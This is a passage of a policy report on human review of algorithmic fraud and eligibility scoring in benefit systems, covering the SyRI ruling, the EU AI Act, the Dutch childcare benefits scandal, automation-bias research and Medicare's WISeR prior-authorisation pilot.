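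British law doesn't require DWP to leave refusals of Universal Credit advances to its staff. The Social Security Act 1998 allows DWP to make benefit decisions by computer, so its promise that a person always decides is largely a policy that a later minister could drop.

### What may an agency score?

The best-known European ruling against a system for detecting benefit fraud concerned Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which the Dutch government used to find people worth investigating for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. SyRI didn't refuse or reclaim anything. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how the system worked.

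Municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax authority could ask a minister to link their records. The model awarded points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs. A warning sign could be, for example, a bank balance that had grown very quickly. Anyone who scored above a cut-off became a potential hit. Analysts then removed false positives and sent the remaining names to the agencies as risk reports. An agency could not penalise anyone based on a risk report alone.

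The court nevertheless found that a risk report significantly affected a person's private life. The government could keep it for two years, and the police and prosecutors could ask to see it, usually without the person knowing it existed. The court tested the legislation against the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and did not decide whether the report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

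The court agreed with the government on some points, accepting that fraud was serious enough to justify new measures and that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. It also rejected the argument that the government had to prove in advance that SyRI worked. Earlier Dutch rulings had allowed agencies to link limited sets of data to choose cases for inspection.

But SyRI could draw on 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would not qualify. No independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all the data it used. The model was also secret. The government said it was a simple decision tree that didn't learn from data, but gave the court no way to verify this.

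The secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. The government had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the system would make biased links to poverty or a migration background. The court did not consider the analysts' check for false positives a sufficient safeguard, because their selection method was also secret.

The court declared the legislation unlawful because it was too hard to verify to justify the intrusion. This was a district court's ruling on one unusually broad law, so it doesn't make every fraud score unlawful. An agency that used five relevant facts and let an independent body inspect the model would have a much stronger case. But under the ruling, an agency can't make a scoring system lawful merely by having an official review each flag.

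The EU's AI Act instead sorts systems by their purpose. It bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and allows the rest, with extra duties for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these include systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits.

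The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a web page with draft examples, classes as high-risk a system that flags benefit applications for investigation, even when a human case handler then assesses the claim. The Commission reasons that a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. It rejects the argument, which an agency might make, that a fraud score only selects applications and doesn't evaluate anyone's eligibility.

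| Use of AI | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Flags suspicious benefit applications for an official | High-risk |
| Ranks income support applications by eligibility when staff are short | High-risk |
| Translates a benefit application | Covered, but exempt as a procedural or preparatory task |
| Summarises medical reports that the official must also check | Covered, but exempt for the same reason |
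| Says which office should handle an application | Outside the benefits category |
| Checks companies' claims for reimbursement | Outside the benefits category |
| Selects tax returns for an ordinary audit | Not listed as high-risk |

The exemption for preparatory tasks won't cover most fraud models, because under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system in one of the listed categories is always high-risk if it profiles people. A score that uses someone's income, address and past claims to estimate whether they are committing fraud is almost certainly profiling. In the SyRI case, neither side disputed that linking people's files was profiling.

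The Act's credit-scoring category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, but its public benefits category has no such exception. Lawmakers evidently knew how to exempt fraud detection and didn't do so for benefits, which makes the Commission's interpretation convincing.

A public health insurer's model is high-risk if it flags a patient's application for sickness benefit, but appears to fall outside the benefits category if it checks reimbursement claims from a hospital company. It is less clear whether the category includes checks on a doctor who bills under her own name, because the Commission's example covers only companies.

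The Act treats tax administration more lightly. Its recitals (artificialintelligenceact.eu) state that systems used for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems, and the Act's high-risk list has no separate entry for tax audits. But the benefits category depends on what a system does, so a tax authority that also pays benefits could have one model that falls under the high-risk rules and another that does not.

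The different treatment has some justification. Recital 58 on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that people need certain benefits and services to participate fully in society, and claimants typically depend on the authority that pays them. But a low earner may depend just as much on a tax refund due this month. A wealthy company needs this protection less, so a rule that distinguished between kinds of taxpayer might work better than leaving out ordinary audits altogether.

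In July 2026 an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the duties for this type of high-risk system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026), so agencies have time to prepare. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers access to essential services and notes a grace period for some older systems. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

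The Commission's interpretation could change. Its guidelines on classification were still drafts in late July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), and they won't bind the courts even when final. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) says the Commission plans to adopt them by the end of 2026.

The AI Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. Robodebt divided a year's income by 26, so the same scheme in an EU country would probably fall outside the Act, however many people it harmed. Article 22 of the GDPR could still cover it, because that article applies to any automated processing of personal data, including simple arithmetic.

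### What must the process contain?

Germany has put a form of risk-based triage into its tax code. Section 88(5), which the legal database juris publishes in English, lets tax authorities use automated risk management systems to judge which cases need further investigation. These systems must meet four minimum requirements:

- They select enough cases at random for officials to review comprehensively.
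- Officials review the cases that the system singles out.
- Officials can also choose cases themselves for a comprehensive review.
- The authorities regularly check whether the system is achieving its aims.

Each requirement deals with a different weakness of scoring. The random cases reveal errors in returns that the system rates as safe, which reduces the selective labels problem. Officials can pick cases themselves, so they can act on a suspicion that the system has no data for. Regular checks can show that a model has stopped working. Officials must review flagged cases, so a flag can't turn directly into a tax bill.

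However, section 155(4) of the German code allows fully automated tax assessments unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can create such a reason by writing in a part of the return meant for further information. This safeguard takes little effort and lets a taxpayer who knows that her situation is unusual get an official to look at it before the authority decides.

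The German rules also don't specify how many random cases are enough, how thoroughly officials must review a flagged case, or whether anyone must test for discrimination. The code normally gives taxpayers a chance to comment before an official act affects their rights, especially if the authority intends to depart from the tax return to their disadvantage. But it lets authorities skip this step in some circumstances, including when an automated system issues the act. Taxpayers may therefore have to wait for the bill before they can object.

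American constitutional law is more concerned with when a person gets to respond to the government's case. The government can't deprive people of property without due process of law, and in Goldberg v. Kelly (1970) the Supreme Court applied this to welfare benefits. New York had been stopping payments before offering a full hearing. The Court required a hearing before payments stopped, because an eligible person might otherwise have nothing to live on while waiting for one.

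The hearing could be fairly informal, but the recipient had to receive the reasons in advance, speak in person and be able to question the witnesses against them. An impartial official then had to decide using only the law and the evidence from the hearing. These rules make it hard to justify ending welfare on the basis of a secret risk score, since the recipient could not question it.

Six years later, the Court declined to extend this protection to disability insurance. In Mathews v. Eldridge (1976), it set out three factors for deciding how much process the government owes someone:

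- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to take it from them wrongly, and how much another safeguard would help
- what the government would lose, including the cost of the safeguard

George Eldridge had answered a questionnaire and could respond in writing before his payments stopped, but he would get a full hearing only afterwards. The Court found this was enough. Disability insurance doesn't depend on financial need, so the Court expected recipients to have other support more often than people on welfare. It also thought medical reports were easier to judge on paper than disputes about someone's honesty.

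False positives strengthen the case for review under the Mathews test, because most automatic refusals in the worked example would be wrong and careful review would prevent nearly all of those mistakes. An agency would struggle to argue that review was too expensive, unless the amounts at stake were tiny. A match with a highly reliable record would need less checking.

The test can go wrong if judges misread the error rate. In Mathews, 3.3% of all decisions were reversed, but 58.6% of appealed decisions were. The lower figure counts every decision that wasn't appealed as correct. The higher figure is also misleading, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A random sample of decisions would have given the Court a better estimate.

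Neither ruling covers how an agency may choose which files to open. Due process protects people when the government takes something from them, so an agency is largely free under these rulings to select cases by score as long as payments continue. First-time applicants may have weaker protection, because the Supreme Court has never clearly held that they have the same property right as people who already receive a benefit.

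Federal policy partly fills this gap. In April 2025 the White House's budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies use AI. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their impact and monitor them afterwards. They must also train their operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer a way to appeal.

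The phrase "principal basis" raises the same difficulty as "draws strongly". The IRS tool that pauses refunds for suspected identity theft could well qualify, because the pause follows from the tool's output. It is easier to argue that a model that suggests which lines of a return to audit has only a minor influence. An agency can also waive some of the requirements. The memorandum doesn't directly bind the states, which run food stamps and unemployment insurance, so a state's scoring tool may not have to meet these standards.

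Australia has so far reformed the institutions around automated decisions more than the decisions themselves. The Royal Commission into Robodebt recommended a new legal framework in which agencies would explain their use of automation in plain language, give people a clear way to seek review and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. It also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government accepted the recommendations, some only in principle, and began consulting on a framework in late 2024.

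Australia also replaced its main administrative tribunal in October 2024 and revived the Administrative Review Council, which monitors the whole administrative law system. The council's role addresses one of Robodebt's worst features, which was that the department kept using the same calculation after losing individual cases. A council that looks for patterns across cases might have warned of the problem earlier. However, it can't force a department to stop, and Robodebt's managers had already ignored legal advice.

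### What must the citizen be told?

Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. In 2025 the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in the case of an Austrian woman refused a phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. If it claimed this would reveal trade secrets, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her rights against the company's.

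This right is much weaker for someone whom a score has only selected for review, because the strongest duties apply to automated decisions. EU countries can also restrict the right by law to protect important public interests, including taxation and social security. The AI Act goes further by giving people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that significantly harms them, even if an official made the decision. Agencies will also have to tell people when they use such a system on them.

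In the UK, the duty to tell people about automated decisions doesn't apply if a human was meaningfully involved. DWP says that an official makes every decision about an advance, so on its account claimants have no right under these rules to be told about the model. DWP has published a transparency record for the tool, but it withheld the contents of 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects information whose disclosure could harm law enforcement, subject to a public interest test.

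Some of this secrecy is reasonable, but the risk that fraudsters will exploit disclosure depends on how easily they can change the facts that raise the score. The wages an employer reports to the tax authority are harder for a claimant to alter than a figure she types into a form. DWP could therefore disclose that it compares wages with tax records, which would help fraudsters little, and keep the exact thresholds secret.

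Other gaps in the record are harder to justify. DWP has withheld the model's name, how often staff use it, how the department cleaned the training data and whether those data represent the people the model scores. The name seems unlikely to help a criminal. Knowing how often the model flags requests might help slightly, since a very low number could encourage fraudsters to take a chance. But without that number, nobody outside DWP can work out how many honest people the model affects.

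German law also requires some secrecy, forbidding the authorities to publish details of their risk management systems if doing so could endanger the consistent and lawful collection of tax. But the law sets out the four minimum requirements publicly, so taxpayers at least know which safeguards the system must have. The record for DWP's model also discloses two safeguards, a human decision and a control group, but no statute requires DWP to keep either.

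In the SyRI case, The Hague District Court wanted either insight into the model or other legal safeguards to make up for the secrecy. It didn't demand that the government publish everything. An independent body that could inspect the model and publish its findings might be enough. The IMA's examination of DWP's model falls short of this because it concerned only EU citizens.

From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must say in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they use software to make. The rule also covers software that does something "substantially and directly related" to such a decision, so an agency can't avoid it just by having an official sign the result. But a claimant won't learn from this general statement that a score led to her review, and she probably won't learn much about how the score works.

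DWP's staff can't tell claimants whether the model selected them, because they don't know which referrals came from it. The department also has no separate appeal process for the model. An appeal can correct a mistaken refusal, but the person who hears it may never learn that a model was involved. If the model selects far too many foreign nationals, for example, those whose advances an official approves can't appeal, because they weren't refused.

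## Do human reviewers correct the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers correct some of the machine's mistakes, but their involvement doesn't guarantee it. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2005 and 2019. For the last several of those years, officials reviewed the applications a risk model had selected.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

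The Dutch state pays between a third and 96% of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, with the highest share going to those with the lowest incomes. It pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so there are always some parents who have to repay a little. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, began scoring applications with what it called the risk classification model.

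Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model worked. The model added up points for several dozen risk factors, some of which carried more points than others. Its developers had compared past applications that turned out to be correct with ones that turned out to be incorrect, and the model adjusted itself as new results came in. The tax authority automatically approved applications with low scores. It sent those with the highest scores to an official and immediately suspended those families' payments.

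The official knew that the application had scored high but not why. If the family's reported income had raised the score, she could not tell that she should check the income. She had to search the whole file for something wrong, and because the scheme involved contracts, hours, hourly rates and personal contributions, she could probably find something. Officials asked parents for more evidence but would not explain what was missing or which information they doubted.

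One risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it got higher scores. The Dutch government told Amnesty that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. That claim is hard to accept, because two families whose applications differed only in citizenship would have received different scores.

The recovery rules then determined how much a family had to repay. Suppose a family had childcare costs of €12,500 and received €12,000 in benefit, so it had to pay the remaining €500 itself. If it paid only €400, the tax authority could reclaim the whole €12,000, which is 120 times the shortfall. A missing signature on the childcare contract could have the same result. Poorer families had received more benefit, so they had more to repay.

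Amnesty reports that when someone the tax authority had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000, the authority also assumed intent or gross negligence without checking. The family's €12,000 was therefore due at once, because this assumption made them ineligible for the usual repayment plan, under which people paid what they could for two years and the authority then stopped pursuing the rest.

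A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the government had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The data protection authority separately fined the tax authority €2.75m for processing data on applicants' dual nationality, calling the processing "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines, the tax authority had used these data in its risk system and should have deleted them by January 2014. The tax authority told Pinsent Masons that it had stopped using them in the model in October 2018, almost five years after that deadline.

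### How much of the harm came from the model?

The model probably caused less of the harm than its fame suggests. Amnesty itself calls it a small but important part of the scandal. The accusations began eight years before the tax authority introduced the model, and the recovery rule dates from the scheme's early years. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld that rule until October 2019.

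Officials also discriminated without using the model. After an alert about possible fraud by 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they searched the database for everyone with that nationality and investigated all 6,047 applicants they found. In another case, an anti-fraud team visited 16 childminders linked to an agency in Eindhoven and found no evidence of fraud. The tax authority still classified 317 of the agency's clients as fraudsters, almost all of whom had dual citizenship. The team assumed that 80% of the people it investigated were guilty, but the authority had no figures to support this.

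Officials also had a budgetary reason not to look for innocent explanations. The tax authority had to show that its new fraud detection methods, including the model, recovered enough money to cover their costs, and each family allowed to keep its benefit made that target harder to meet.

The official findings don't show how much of the harm each of these causes produced, but we can ask what would have happened if the government had changed only one of them.

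| Single change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Select applications at random instead of by score | Fewer investigations of foreign nationals, but a missing signature still costs a family everything |
| Reclaim only the amount overpaid | The family in the example repays about €100 instead of €12,000 |
| Tell parents which fact is in doubt | Many could have answered the accusation |
| Keep paying during the investigation | Innocent families avoid rent arrears while they wait |

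The second change, which doesn't involve software, would probably have prevented the most harm. The model selected which people were exposed to a harsh rule, and it selected foreign nationals more often.

The rule also helps explain why human review achieved so little. The law treated a trivial defect as serious, so an official who found a missing signature had, by the authority's standards, confirmed that the application was wrong rather than overlooked the model's mistake. Her finding could then be used to train the model to select similar families.

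Some staff did object. An employee who handled parents' complaints between 2014 and 2016 told his supervisor several times that the authority was treating the parents unfairly. Sandra Palmen, an in-house lawyer, reported unlawful conduct in 2017. Neither had the power to change the policy, and nobody with that power acted on their warnings.

### Do people defer to a score?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It may explain cases like the Dutch one, but experimental findings are more complicated.

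In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how ordinary people use risk scores. They recruited 554 people online, who read short descriptions of criminal defendants and estimated the risk that each would fail to return to court or be arrested again. Some participants also saw a computer's risk score. Their predictions were less accurate than the score alone, so their adjustments made it worse on average. They also couldn't tell how accurate they or the score had been. Seeing the score raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

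A second experiment by Green and Chen, published in 2021, is closer to benefit work. It had 2,140 participants, some of whom decided whether to grant government loans for home improvements. Seeing a risk score made them more cautious about any given level of risk, and this change reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. A score can therefore make people less generous even as it makes their predictions more accurate. The equivalent in a benefit office would be an official who starts demanding more proof over doubts she used to let pass.

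These participants were members of the public with no training and nothing at stake, so the results may not apply to officials. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested Dutch civil servants in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). They ran three experiments in which people received advice on a personnel decision and other information that contradicted it. They told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

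| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm more than the expert? | Followed advice more when it matched an ethnic stereotype? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 | No | Not tested |
| Second | 904 | No | Yes |
| Third, civil servants only | 1,345 | No | No |

The middle column, often taken as evidence against automation bias, shows that people did not trust a computer more than an expert. It does not show whether they checked the advice from either. An official who accepts every referral from an experienced colleague will probably accept every referral from a model too.

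The last column concerns what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a prejudice and ignoring it otherwise. This may be more dangerous than always following the advice, because it can make decisions unfair even when the model is fair. The civil servants did not show it, but they took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, when Dutch officials had just read about discrimination by algorithm. The researchers think awareness of the scandal explains the result, but that awareness may not last.

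### The screeners who noticed

The best evidence that reviewers can correct a machine comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at the county's child abuse hotline use a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. Because of the fault, the software calculated some scores from wrong inputs, so staff saw numbers that were too high or too low.

Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared the two versions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong than when it was right. This held even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to override the recommendation. Staff had not been told about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could see that the score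 didn't fit the case.

In this study, a wrong score is one that differs from what the model should have produced. The study therefore shows that staff can catch a malfunction, but not that they would notice a prejudice built into a model that was working as intended. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found encouraging evidence about such prejudice in the same county. Staff decisions left a gap of 9% between the shares of Black and white children whose reports were investigated, compared with the 20% gap that would have resulted if staff had simply followed the score.

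The screeners in Allegheny knew things that the model did not, whereas Green and Chen's participants had only a few facts and a score already based on similar facts. The worked example of 6,650 flagged claims shows why this difference matters. Suppose a reviewer has no new information and approves half of the flagged claims at random. She prevents 2,425 wrongful refusals but also pays 900 wrong claims, and only 27% of her refusals are right, the same share as if the software had refused every flagged claim. Her review makes the system more lenient but no more accurate, and to improve its accuracy she needs new information, such as a payslip or the answers from a phone call.

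Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. That shortfall was 0.23 of a standard deviation, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 41st. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

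Human review of benefit flags should usually belong to the first kind. A fraud model whose flags are mostly false is unreliable in any single case, and an official who obtains the right document can easily do better. Review is harder to justify for accuracy when the machine is nearly always right and the official has no additional information.

### What changes with language models?

A language model can give a reviewer written reasons, whereas a risk score is only a number. The reasons could help her by showing which payslip conflicts with which form. They could also persuade her of something false, because a wrong explanation may be as well written as a right one.

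Few studies have looked at officials who use language models, so the closest evidence comes from other professions. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI critically diagnosed written cases with help from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the model's advice on some cases. These doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and used invented patients, but it suggests that expertise and training don't fully protect reviewers from a model's mistakes when they have no other source to check.

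*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, studies a Wisconsin judge who received a conventional risk score in randomly chosen cases and decided the rest without one. The score did not make the judge's bail decisions measurably more accurate. The researchers also calculated that the score or a language model would have done worse than the judge if either had made the decisions alone. These results support keeping a person in charge, but they weaken the expectation that a score will improve that person's judgement. The study covered only one judge, and newer language models may do better.

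In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a summary of the field, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that human oversight clearly fails easily, but that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood. The 20 researchers, who come from several disciplines, warn of an "illusion of human control", which arises when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

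In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that they have two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require, such as recognising when a score is wrong. Second, the policies still make flawed systems acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that official is blamed instead of the people who bought, built or approved the system.

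Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision, then show with evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would review both claims before the agency could use the algorithm. The EU's AI Act already requires human oversight for high-risk systems, but a provider can design for it without running an experiment to show that it works.

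British practice partly supports Green. DWP defends its advances model mainly on the grounds that an official reviews each flagged request. It does this even when the complaint is about whom the model selects, which the official cannot correct.

His critics can reply that the evidence for human review is better than he suggests. Allegheny's screeners recognised wrong scores. In Michigan's early figures, fraud findings with some staff involvement were wrong about half as often as fully automated ones. Weak review can also be much better than none if an agency would use the score with or without it. In the worked example, reviewers who defer half the time still spare 2,425 people a wrongful refusal.

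Green could dispute the assumption that the system will be used "whatever happens". If the promise of human review persuades a parliament to allow a system, the fair comparison is with having no system, and by that comparison those reviewers have allowed 2,425 wrongful refusals. The right comparison depends on the politics of each case. Robodebt and MiDAS suggest that governments will sometimes automate with no serious promise of review, so removing the promise would not necessarily stop a system.

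Another reply is that oversight need not rest on one caseworker. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers: one person checks individual outputs, another watches for patterns over weeks or months and can have the model retrained, and a third enforces the rules. A Dutch official looking at a single file could not see that foreign nationals got higher scores, but an analyst with 10,000 files could have seen it in an afternoon. This is close to Green's own proposal, since both move responsibility from the caseworker to the institution. His critique is strongest against laws that require a human reviewer and nothing more.

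### WISeR: a doctor signs, but a contractor gains

A current American pilot tests whether human review still works when there is a financial incentive to agree with the machine. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has traditionally required advance approval for only a few procedures. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began the six-year pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

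There are good reasons to check the services on its list, which include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds that don't heal. According to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*, average spending on a skin substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, and skin substitutes accounted for $10.3bn of the $12.3bn that Medicare spent on WISeR services that year. Emergency care and treatment that can't safely wait are exempt.

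In each state, one private company does the reviews. A doctor can ask the company for approval before the treatment, or treat the patient and have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. Software, including AI, helps compare the request with Medicare's coverage rules. A licensed clinician has to agree to any refusal, and CMS (2025) promised at the outset that clinicians, "not machines", would make the final decision to refuse. Because that rule applies only to refusals, the design resembles the compromise in which software approves claims and people decide refusals. But it does more than select cases, because patients whose doctors ask first have to wait for the answer.

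WISeR companies earn a percentage of the savings attributed to their work. According to a text from the Senate record reproduced on congress.wiki (2026), Medicare instead pays its regular contractors what their reviews cost, so they gain nothing by refusing. The table shows what a WISeR company earns under rules described by National Law Review.

| What happens to the request | Company's share of savings |
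|---|---|
| The company approves it | Nothing |
| The company refuses it and the doctor gives up | Paid |
| The company refuses it, then approves it when resubmitted within 120 days | Nothing |
| The company refuses it, the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal | Taken back |

CMS presents these rules as safeguards against wrongful refusals, and they do remove the reward when a doctor fights back. The trouble is the doctor who doesn't. For each refusal:

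expected payment = company's share × price × probability that the refusal stands

If the company receives 20% of what a refusal saves, and half of all wrongful refusals stand, wrongly refusing a $2,000 procedure earns it $200 on average, while approving the procedure earns it nothing. The doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes, but she isn't paid for the staff time each attempt takes.

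The main check on careless refusals is that CMS pays vendors less if they score badly on quality. If the reductions are large enough, such refusals will lose the vendors money. This evidently did not reassure the agency's own actuary, who warned that vendors had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, in the campaigning newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. The article puts the vendors' share of the value of a refused claim at up to 25%. For a skin substitute at the 2024 average price, that would be as much as $5,300 per refusal.

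A clinician can judge every file honestly and still work for a firm that gives her too many. If she had to rule on 60 proposed refusals in an eight-hour day, she would have eight minutes for each patient's records. Critics quoted in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* argue that clinicians with such heavy workloads will frequently defer to the AI. That is plausible, but proving it would take figures on how often WISeR's clinicians overrule the software and how long they spend on each case.

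### What has gone wrong so far

A lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has made CMS release records about the pilot. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, says the records it obtained show widespread delays and denials, and include reports of harm to patients. EFF opposes the programme, so the letters that CMS itself sent to the companies are more telling. Hanson describes them in a Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*:

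- In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter on 6 February, some for as long as 23 days. The company's limit for a first decision was three days.
- In Arizona, CMS learned in late February that the company had sent doctors and patients no decision letters at all.
- In Washington, doctors had received blank or incomplete letters, and CMS saw "denial patterns that raise questions" about whether the company was following its guidance.
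- In Ohio, the company missed even an extended deadline for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened to withhold payment.

The New Jersey and Arizona companies blamed a rushed start and said they had since fixed most or all of the problems. A late letter doesn't mean the decision was wrong, and as Hanson points out, the correspondence doesn't establish that anyone lost care they needed. But a blank letter prevents correction, because the doctor can't supply the missing X-ray report if nobody tells her it's missing. The Dutch parents also weren't told what was missing.

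Correcting a mistake can take weeks. Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington who could not walk because of back pain, waited three weeks for an answer about a steroid injection and was refused. Approval took another four weeks, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered. The approval formally corrected the mistake, and the company presumably earned nothing from the refusal.

Early research shows that the pilot has reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that in the first six months of 2026, steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5% relative to other states. The combined fall was about 16%. Neprash said the key question, whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary,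 remains open.

Delay may also explain some of the fall. Washington hospitals told their trade association in April that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. If every procedure in a state were delayed by four weeks and none were refused, the first 26 weeks would contain only 22 weeks' worth of procedures, a drop of 15%. Figures for the second half of the year should show how much care was postponed and how much never happened. An independent reviewer would have to check random samples of both refusals and approvals to distinguish unnecessary care from needed care.

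### Where the pilot stands in Congress

Congress has tried to stop WISeR in two ways, and both have failed so far. The first became possible on 12 May 2026, when GAO concluded that the pilot is legally a rule, as Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* explains. CMS should therefore have submitted it to Congress, which can vote to overturn a new rule. GAO also found that the pilot in effect transfers authority over certain claims to the companies, which is hard to reconcile with the promise that clinicians decide. Democrats introduced resolutions to repeal the pilot, but on 16 July the Senate voted 46 to 50 against taking up its version, according to Legilist's *SJRES 198* (2026).

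The second route is to cut off the pilot's funding, which some Republicans have supported. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would bar federal money for WISeR or anything like it in traditional Medicare, as Olsen (2026) reports in *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*. The bill stalled, and the temporary spending law that Congress passed instead left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so the next spending bill is another chance to end the pilot. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. CMS has said that it may add more companies, regions and services.

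### When do reviewers correct the score?

Reviewers seem to need independent evidence most of all. The Allegheny screeners had it and caught wrong scores, while the Pakistani doctors had only the written case and the model's advice, and were misled. The evidence must also be relevant to the point in doubt. A WISeR clinician has the patient's medical records, an advantage over an official who sees only a data match, but those records may not show that the patient can no longer climb her stairs.

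Authority to change the outcome matters almost as much. A Dutch official could perhaps see that a missing signature was an innocent slip, but the tax authority's interpretation of the law did not let her treat it as one. Allegheny's staff departed from wrong scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so reviewers seem able to correct mistakes under a reasonable check on their discretion. An employer that earns money only when its reviewers say no is a more serious obstacle, because it can influence them through the workload it sets and the people it promotes, without overruling any of them.

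The effect of time is harder to assess because these studies did not vary how much of it reviewers had. But reviewers need time to use their other advantages. A reviewer who is allowed to phone an employer will not do so with only eight minutes per case.

Experience probably helps reviewers, mostly by teaching them what an ordinary case looks like. Allegheny's screeners had it, but the temporary staff who suspended Child Benefit did not. Experience can also lead reviewers to believe that four in five suspects are guilty. They need feedback to keep their judgment accurate, and benefit agencies provide very little. After ten years, a reviewer may have handled thousands of cases and still not know how often she was right. She learns that she wrongly refused a claim only if the claimant appeals and someone passes on the result, and she may never learn that she wrongly approved one.

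## How can human review be designed so that it works?

Human review works best when officials have time to look for evidence themselves and the agency regularly tests whether they catch mistakes. The agency has to set this up before the first case arrives, starting with what officials see when they open a file.

### Hiding the score

Blind referral, which DWP uses for Universal Credit advances, hides the risk score and the model's involvement from the official reviewing the claim. This protects her from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one sees. An official who reads "83% likely to be fraudulent" before she opens the bank statement may find an ordinary cash deposit suspicious.

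Hiding the score isn't enough by itself, because if every case in the queue came from the model, officials would soon work out that every claimant was a suspect. DWP mixes in low-risk control cases, which guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to look mainly for evidence that supports an existing suspicion. These cases can also reveal fraudulent requests that the model missed.

If these control cases make up one case in twenty, an official who assumes that the model flagged every case will be right 95% of the time. Raising their share to half means she has to read the file to tell whether a case was flagged, but staff then spend half their time on people the model rated as low-risk.

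Including control cases also delays some people's payments. For an advance, the delay is presumably about a day, as it is for flagged requests that officials approve. That is a small delay, but it would be hard to justify if reviews took weeks. An agency with slow reviews should keep paying people in the control group, and hide the payment status from officials so that they can't use it to identify those cases.

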